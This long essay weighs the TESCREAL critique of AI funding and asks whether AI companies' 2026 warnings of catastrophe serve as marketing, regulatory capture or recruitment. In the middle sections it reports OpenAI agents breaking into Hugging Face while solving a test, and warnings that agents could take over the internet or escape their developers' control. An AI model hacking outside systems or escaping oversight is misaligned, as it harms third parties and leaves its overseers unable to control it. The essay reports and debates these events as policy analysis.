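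Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon get very strange. The acronym can help a confused outsider see these assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

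Torres also fears that people who expect paradise will justify almost anything to reach it. Longtermists have written that tiny reductions in the risk of extinction could outweigh many present deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant examples, and that effective altruists rarely follow their own arguments all the way to repugnant conclusions. They call stopping early "getting off the crazy train". Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years does not need an elaborate philosophy to worry about it.

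That is a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, but Brennan says much less about whether these ideas caused the race to build AGI. He spends much of the essay attacking Torres's call to slow or halt technological innovation. Halting it might well be disastrous, but that wouldn't show that Torres is wrong about Silicon Valley.

James Hughes, a sociologist who has long defended left-wing transhumanism, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a hostile blog post, quotes at length Hughes's description of his own position, which he called "technoprogressivism". He thought that automation could free people from work, but only if they acted together to make sure that everyone benefited. His supporters wanted a guaranteed basic income. In Bungacast's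 *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), Hughes and Sennesh were still looking for an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

Hughes shows that someone can be a transhumanist without trusting free markets or wealthy founders. His left-wing politics are a weaker answer to the charge about eugenics, because many early eugenicists were also on the left, including leading members of the Fabian Society. Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory is unfair, because it relies mostly on published books, blog posts and grants and doesn't require a secret plan.

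Some defenders of the label use it more modestly, to explain the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* that this quarrel looks almost insane to anyone who doesn't know the philosophies behind the label. He shares Gebru and Torres's dislike of those philosophies but thinks both camps are sincere.

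*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) separates the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. A person can reject a version that gives AGI a special place in human history and still want safe AI. This distinction is fairer to the many safety researchers who have no interest in space colonies, and critics can use it to address what a person actually believes instead of whom they associate with.

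*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes a "techno-utopian complex" with three parts: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being) and strong longtermism. Grba thinks the complex dominates the study of existential risk, but he adds that views vary within both that field and effective altruism. His account is easier to test than one that groups seven communities under an acronym, because one can check whether a given founder holds each of the three beliefs.

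Someone's transhumanist beliefs may not be enough to predict what they will do. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of what AI executives say, observes that longtermism can lead people to criticise AGI as a risk to humanity's survival or to pursue it as necessary for humanity's future. Yudkowsky could agree with Altman about how much is at stake and still try to stop the work Altman is funding.

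People arguing about TESCREAL often treat three claims as one: that the ideas share a history, that they influenced early funding, and that they guide spending now. Proving one of these claims would not prove the others.

### A shared history

The extropians, the singularitarians and the rationalists shared people, mailing lists and institutes, so their common history is well documented. Cosmism is connected to them mainly through Goertzel. Effective altruism began separately and later absorbed ideas from Bostrom and the rationalists.

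The claim of a connection with eugenics is also partly right. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "indisputable" that work on existential risk can be tied to racist or eugenic precedents. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the extropians' list in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Gebru and Torres point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people will have more children, but he wrote in the same passage that human evolution was probably too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it.

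An idea's origins are weak evidence of its effects today. Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who also created much of modern statistics, which doctors use to find out whether drugs work. Some of the old attitudes were still present in the 1990s, which is more damaging, but even those do not explain why a company would build a chatbot.

The ambition to build general machine intelligence also has sources other than transhumanism. According to Grba, the mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed their Dartmouth workshop in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and says it ignores the parts of AI's history that do not fit. Gebru partly anticipates this objection by saying that AI has always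 had eugenicist undertones, but she found the direct link in the work of Goertzel, whose own systems had little to do with the language models that later made AGI seem close.

### Early money

Belief clearly affected who got money early on. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk backed DeepMind when it had no product and most researchers considered its aim fanciful. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that Anthropic got hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, which is about right if one counts the investments by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. But both were buying shares, and Bankman-Fried's stake later sold for more than twice what he paid, so the deal would also have appealed to an investor with no interest in saving humanity.

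The figure of tens of billions of dollars is much harder to support. Donors expected to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, far more than in any previous year. In 2021 Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism as a whole, but most of that was money they might give one day, much of it to global health. A large part was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared the following year. The total could reach tens of billions if it includes investments in AI companies, but it would then include money invested for profit.

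An auction in December 2012 gives some idea of what would have happened without transhumanist believers. After their success with image recognition, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students put their tiny new company up for sale. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid. DeepMind could not keep up, and Google won with $44 million. Three large companies therefore wanted the technology badly for ordinary business reasons. Google did have some believers, since Larry Page hired Ray Kurzweil the same month, but a search company had clear commercial uses for software that recognises pictures.

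OpenAI's belief in AGI probably brought the race forward by some years. Large companies without a strong commitment to AGI were slower to bet on general systems. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, after testing it mainly on translation. OpenAI then spent heavily on building larger transformers, which led to GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not release it to the public, partly to protect its reputation and search business.

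Still, OpenAI's researchers did not need to want to live forever or colonise space to believe that larger models would become generally capable. That was a technical prediction, and Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, had good reasons for it from his own experiments. Ideas from the transhumanist network had more influence on the decision to start the company. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop people from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. This argument gave people who feared AGI a reason to build it. A desire for profit alone would not have led them to found a non-profit, though a desire to beat Google might have.

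### Spending now

Amazon and Microsoft did not come out of this network, yet they are among the world's largest spenders on AI. This suggests that transhumanist belief no longer steers the spending, because if it did, companies led by believers should be spending far more than the others. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed both the fear of superintelligence and much of the excitement about language models, but Mark Zuckerberg still announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue general intelligence. He said he was stating this goal publicly because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. A company may therefore talk about AGI partly to hire people who believe in it, so belief can still influence a company whose owners care mainly about selling advertisements.

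Investors' stated aims seem to support Gebru and Torres's argument. Belsunces Gonçalves describes Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a later funding round led by Japan's SoftBank. AGI was a stated goal of both. But Microsoft also got technology for its own products, and began adding it to its search engine within weeks. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* finds a "straightforwardly commercial logic" in Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement to define AGI by the profits it makes. This definition suggests that transcending the human body was not the companies' main aim.

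SoftBank is a better example of belief influencing investment. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, has been predicting the singularity since at least 2017 and has said that he was born to bring about superintelligence. But he also made enormous bets on taxi apps and shared offices, so he might have invested heavily in AI even without these beliefs.

Chinese laboratories are the most useful comparison, because few of their founders had any known connection with the extropians or effective altruism. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money from a hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023 to build AGI. In interviews he talked about curiosity and about wanting China to contribute original research instead of following others. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective, and promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for computing over three years. Scientific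 curiosity, national pride and the prospect of selling computing can evidently also lead people to pursue AGI.

This shows that the race can continue without transhumanists, but not that it would have started without them. DeepSeek and Alibaba announced these aims after ChatGPT had shown what was possible. China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, soon after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players. In each case, people with other motives were responding to the work of a laboratory with roots in the network.

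Governments had military reasons to race for AI before the modern transhumanist movement had properly formed. America began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing their use in weapons and military planning. Generals can want better targeting or faster code-breaking without holding transhumanist beliefs. But if military interest had been the only motive, governments would probably have funded more specialised systems than a chatbot, so it explains the rivalry between states better than it explains the form that AI took.

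The founders' own statements are mixed. Altman told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that he had joined the waiting list of a company that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading, which is clearly a transhumanist goal. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI might double the human lifespan, but he also complained about company leaders who talk like prophets. Hassabis has always said that he wants to understand intelligence and use it to advance science, a goal he shares with many researchers who have never read transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom.

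Some of their enthusiasm may come from novels. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) examines the interest of Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jeff Bezos in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run a society without poverty. Amodei discusses one of these novels near the end of his essay. Someone could come to want superintelligence by reading such books without ever meeting an extropian, so a founder who shares the vision did not necessarily get it from the bundle.

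Public statements are also a poor guide to motives because founders have reasons to make their choices look inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses an essay in which Altman begins the story of AI with people learning to "melt sand" to make chips. This makes AI seem to follow from thousands of years of progress and leaves out the investors and executives who made particular decisions. Both a sincere believer and a chief executive who needed more money for chips might write this way.

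The conflict between belief and money at OpenAI in November 2023 is more revealing. The company's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it to remove Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, although the board's stated reason was that he had not been candid with it, not that he was moving too fast. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

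## Are warnings of AI catastrophe a way to sell AI?

There is little evidence that AI companies warn of catastrophe to sell AI, although the warnings may help them in other ways, especially in hiring. The accusation became common in the autumn of 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development while one of them, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some accusers think the companies warn of danger to make their products sound powerful. Others think the companies want to bring in rules that keep out rivals, make people forget the harm AI already does, or flatter the idealists they hire. Each claim implies something testable about how investors, lobbyists, voters or employees should behave.

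### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

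Events that summer had made people more willing to listen. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve a problem in a test. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, had signed an open letter asking the American government to coordinate a global slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, and he warned that within six to 12 months a group of more capable agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Companies would give independent evaluators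 access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said they broadly agreed, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused followers of effective altruism of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. In the same essay, which The Free Press Journal summarised, he presented Sam Bankman-Fried as an example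 of how talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. Bankman-Fried is a fair warning about trusting people because of their ideals, but Palantir sells AI, so Sankar also has a financial interest in the argument.

The companies kept raising the subject. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

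### Danger as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant mainly academics and journalists who believe a company's boasts and turn them into warnings. For example, if a company tells advertisers that its app can control what people want, a critic who warns the public about mind control is repeating the sales pitch.

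Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, discusses warnings from people inside AI companies. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he argues that a machine able to destroy humanity also sounds like one that deserves a huge share of society's money. The risk even gives companies a reason to keep building, since they can say that less careful people would otherwise build it first.

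The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters believe people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". She has a point about the coverage, since the resignation of one junior researcher got more attention than years of work on discrimination by software. But reporters who look outside the industry also find worried experts.

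Seymour's case rests partly on the technical claim that a language model no more has goals of its own than a thermostat does. He thinks researchers first describe a model as if it had goals, because this helps them predict its behavior, and then slip into treating those goals as real causes. His criticism of loose language is reasonable, but it does little to show that the models are less dangerous, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had goals of their own.

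The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that awe at AI's power brings in funding, and that AI companies can profit from predictions of apocalypse, as weapons manufacturers have before them. The comparison fits only some of the warnings. An arms maker advertises what a missile will do to the enemy, not the chance that it will hit the customer. A company that warns that terrorists could misuse its model implies that the model is powerful, but a warning that people may lose control of the model also implies that it may not follow instructions. That is a serious defect in a product that a bank might connect to its accounts.

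### Why frightening stories spread

*Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) suggests why pessimism might help a technology even when nobody intends it to. People have limited attention each day, while the number of films, articles and scientific announcements competing for it keeps growing. Researchers and companies need public attention because it makes a technology harder for funders to ignore, and both concern and enthusiasm can attract it.

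Audétat's main example is the fear that machines would take jobs. In 2013 two Oxford academics, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. Newspapers turned this into a forecast that machines would do half of all jobs by 2034. Banks and consultancies then published higher estimates, and governments felt pressure to produce national AI strategies. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would offset the losses, but Audétat says these had almost no effect in the media, probably because they contained no striking figure.

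He argues that dark stories appeal to people because, after years of promises about curing cancer and ending ageing, "disruption" sounded believable and a wonderful future no longer did. This is plausible, but he did not count articles or compare funding for technologies that people feared with funding for those they liked. Frey and Osborne were also academics, not people selling AI, so a frightening forecast can spread widely without a company behind it.

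Audétat says that the grand predictions calmed down almost overnight after two events in March 2018. An Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how a firm had misused Facebook data in politics. If all bad news about AI helped to sell it, these events should have done so too. Perhaps people are impressed by the idea of a machine cleverer than they are, but not by a real machine's failures.

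Audétat's account fits the reaction to Coxon well. A year earlier, MIRI's leaders had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with much the same message. Coxon added a personal story about a young man giving up his job, and Hubinger gave a number.

### What investors and the public did

Investors sold AI stocks on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. If warnings of catastrophe advertise AI, the essay should have made investors want more of it. Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent and its rival AMD 4 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11 per cent. The falls had been larger earlier in the day, when The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reported that an index of chip companies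 had dropped 6 per cent.

But investors were reacting to a proposed slowdown as well as to the danger, and a slowdown would mean fewer orders for chips. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy the chips, rose that day. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors had begun to distinguish companies that need AI spending to continue from companies that could profit by cutting it. So a shareholder in an AI company might welcome a slowdown because it would reduce spending, whether or not danger makes AI sound impressive.

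This suggests a more cynical reading, in which Amodei wanted a slowdown because it would save Anthropic money before its share sale. But a slowdown would not have saved much immediately, because Anthropic's data-centre contracts would still have applied if it trained its next model more slowly. The company had promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

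Altman said that it was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public and that the company would not do so in 2026. He cited safety, which would be an odd reason to wait if danger attracted investors. But investors were also becoming nervous about AI companies' debts, so he may have had a financial reason to wait.

The warnings did not frighten investors away from Anthropic, which went ahead with its IPO in November. It sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70–78, and they closed the first day at $97.17. Including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic on the day Amodei's essay pushed down Nvidia's shares, according to International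 Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

Rapid sales growth is a simpler explanation for investors' interest in Anthropic than the appeal of danger. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 1,500 in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) talked about business customers and the fear of missing out, not about superintelligence. Anthropic's filings mentioned possible catastrophe, but this is poor evidence of a marketing plan because American law requires companies selling shares to disclose the main risks.

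Investors may also have doubted that Amodei's proposal would change much. Joel Brookhart, who covers AI companies at the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that a company could train new models more slowly and go on selling its existing ones. He expected no "material slowdown". A chief executive risks little by giving a warning that nobody expects to affect sales, so the success of the share sale does not prove that Amodei was sincere, either.

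If the warnings were meant to make ordinary Americans like AI, they do not appear to have worked. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 48 per cent said AI was good enough already and that companies should pause development, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26 per cent thought it was marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Public First, which conducted the poll, is a London firm and not the American political group of the same name. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on a poll published the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it.

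Public opinion affects Anthropic's sales less than it would a soft drink maker's, because most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses. The best way to test whether warnings increase sales would be to show business customers the same product with and without a warning and compare what they would pay. Jensen Huang called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded while he was running Nvidia, which had more to gain from excitement about AI than almost any other company. He could have stayed quiet, so his dismissal suggests he didn't think the scenarios helped sell chips.

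### Rules to keep out rivals

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, suspects the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, and could use it to prevent competition. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar charge against America as a whole. Alberto quotes its claim that Amodei's plan would hold back China through "regulatory monopolies" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

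Suppose every AI developer had to pay $20 million a year for safety audits. The audits would cost Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, about 0.025 per cent of its sales, but would cost a start-up with sales of $100 million a fifth of its sales.

If Anthropic wanted this outcome, one would expect it to lobby for rules that small companies have to follow. Its draft of a federal AI safety bill, which it showed to a few congressional offices and which Politico described in October, is based on a policy framework that exempts them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, so a start-up would not have to comply until it was already a large company.

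The draft better fits another kind of capture, in which companies ask for rules they can easily comply with. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and that the bill would override some state laws.

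Critics outside the AI safety community disliked the high threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill does not cover fraud. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The spending shows that it wanted influence, but a company that sincerely wanted strict rules would also need lobbyists.

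People inside the community were at least as annoyed. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft gave up too much before negotiations began. It also left out the main demand of Amodei's essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. He said Anthropic wanted to override state laws only narrowly and would revise that part of the draft.

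Cimino's explanation is believable because the essay was only a month old, but the gap between the warning and the draft is still the best evidence for the capture argument. A company that thinks agents will be able to take over the internet within a year might be expected to ask for more than the power to go to court once the danger is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill.

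The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also make companies publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to outside review, with the lightest duties for companies that only use other people's AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had not had a hearing by mid-September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation as a minimum and opposed broad limits on what states can do. The capture argument will look weaker if Anthropic now lobbies for a bill as strong as the FRONTIER Act, and much stronger if it fights to weaken that bill.

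Companies can also seek favorable federal rules without frightening anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported in May that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for national standards to replace state laws. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation and make America less competitive. That argument is more persuasive if AI sounds safe. Brockman has publicly warned about AI and now proposes limits on it, but he and his wife were among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

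Anthropic is also unlikely to have Washington under its control. The Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Asking Congress to give the same administration more power to block models is a risky way to gain an advantage over rivals.

Agreements between the laboratories deserve more suspicion than the bill. Competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output because they usually raise prices. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support. The limits Altman and Brockman propose would bind the most advanced companies first, which would give rivals time to catch up. But if companies needed very expensive safeguards to exceed a limit, only a few rich ones might ever do so.

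### Drawing attention away from present harm

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* cites this appeal and defends discussing both. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes the editors' argument more carefully. He argued in *Prospect* that people who write regulations for an imagined future "lose sight of where the real power lies" and neglect the technology they already have.

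If he is right about individuals, reading about extinction should make people less worried about discrimination or false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each person was randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

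The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. It shows how their views of AI's immediate harms differed.

| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| May 2024 | Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| May 2024 | Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 |
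| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| June 2024 | Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| June 2024 | Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.11 |

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing several hypotheses, and it did not appear again in the larger June experiment. Based on the June figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The only clearly significant change in the table was in the opposite direction, an increase of 0.18 points in February.

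As expected, the headlines about extinction led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. This slightly supports the idea that warning of AI's dangers advertises its power, but people can think AI is more capable of killing everyone without wanting to buy it. Even after reading about extinction, people considered immediate harms more likely.

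The experiments showed people five headlines on one occasion, which is weaker exposure than months of news, and measured their opinions straight afterwards. More importantly, they tested readers, not institutions, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can fit both on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

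*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the premises of the distraction argument one at a time and finds them largely unsupported, because attention to AI's immediate harms has not fallen, and has sometimes grown, as people have talked more about extinction. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because interest in everything about AI rose after ChatGPT appeared, and interest in present harms might have risen even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

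Events in September 2026 were also mixed. In the week of Coxon's resignation, California's governor signed bills on auditing AI systems and another to keep addictive features away from children under 16. But the U.S. House of Representatives had only one week left before recessing for the elections, and the full House had not voted on any of the eleven AI bills that committees had passed that summer. If Congress passes only one AI law and it covers only catastrophes, people who care about fraud or discrimination will have good reason to feel that extinction risk displaced their concerns.

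### Recruiting believers

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, thinks AI companies find doomsday arguments tempting because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks". He also called the arguments "sci-fi" in an Associated Press report, which CityNews published as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). His criticism carries some weight because he sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council.

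There is good evidence for part of this. In his November essay, Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of its reputation for a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies copy the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say whatever they think the company wants to hear.

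Scott Alexander described this attraction before the current dispute, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. The essay compares AI to a world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one friendly community. Alexander speculated that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under leaders who cared about safety, so that they could check their work instead of racing. Someone who fears AI may therefore think it responsible to join an AI company, and the company gets a talented employee whatever effect that person has on safety.

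The same fear also makes people leave. After Coxon, Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind, saying that humanity might be running out of time. His colleague Josh Engels had already moved to the testing organisation METR. Robert O'Callahan left a Google DeepMind team that was designing faster AI chips because he thought progress was already too fast. Nobody has compared how many people join because of the danger with how many leave because of it, so it is hard to say whether the companies gain overall. They probably gained when they were small and needed a few committed researchers, but they may gain less now that almost any engineer would consider working for them.

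In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz argues that the way companies treat their staff disproves the claim that AI warnings are marketing. He says that current employees rarely speak about extinction in public because the companies discourage it, and that the most worried feel they have to resign first. Seymour, by contrast, describes Hubinger's post as officially approved. Even if Mowshowitz is right about most employees, a company that used warnings as marketing would still want to control who gave them and when. A measured essay from the chief executive may help the company, while an employee's post saying that colleagues are gambling with everyone's lives probably does not.

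### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander answered all these accusations except the one about recruitment, and called them "clearly false". He belongs to the accused community, so he is not neutral, but his arguments do not depend on trusting him.

He begins with experts outside the large AI companies who are just as worried as those inside. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which about half the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also names people who gave up or risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him shares worth $2 million. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

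Alexander overstates his case when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google for ten years, and Alexander himself mentions that Hinton quit his job there to give his warnings. But this does little to support the marketing theory, because Hinton left so that he could speak freely and had no obvious reason to advertise his former employer. The big surveys also can't easily show that outsiders are exactly as worried as insiders, since they reach few people at the leading laboratories. But many outsiders are worried, which is enough for Alexander's argument.

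He next argues that the leaders believed in the danger before they had companies. Besides the MIRI conversation of 2013, he describes how Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan for avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, Brockman kept asking how to raise more money and win. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 looks a lot like Hedley's plan, so it is hard to believe that Amodei invented it to sell shares.

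The same story is less reassuring about OpenAI. If Hedley remembers it correctly, Brockman saw little commercial value in cooperating on safety in 2017. He may have changed his mind because the systems became more dangerous or because OpenAI became large enough to benefit from agreed limits. Amodei's early record therefore helps him more than it helps other executives who now say similar things.

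Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of the autumn give him some support. The president turned against the companies' warnings, chip shares fell, and nearly half of the public wanted a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban companies from building superintelligence. These would probably be bad results for an advertising campaign. But executives sometimes make foolish plans, and Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had expected, so the warnings did the company little financial harm.

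Together, these arguments are strong against the idea that the companies invented the danger. They are much weaker against Seymour, who already accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere. A sincerely held belief can still spread because it is useful to a company.

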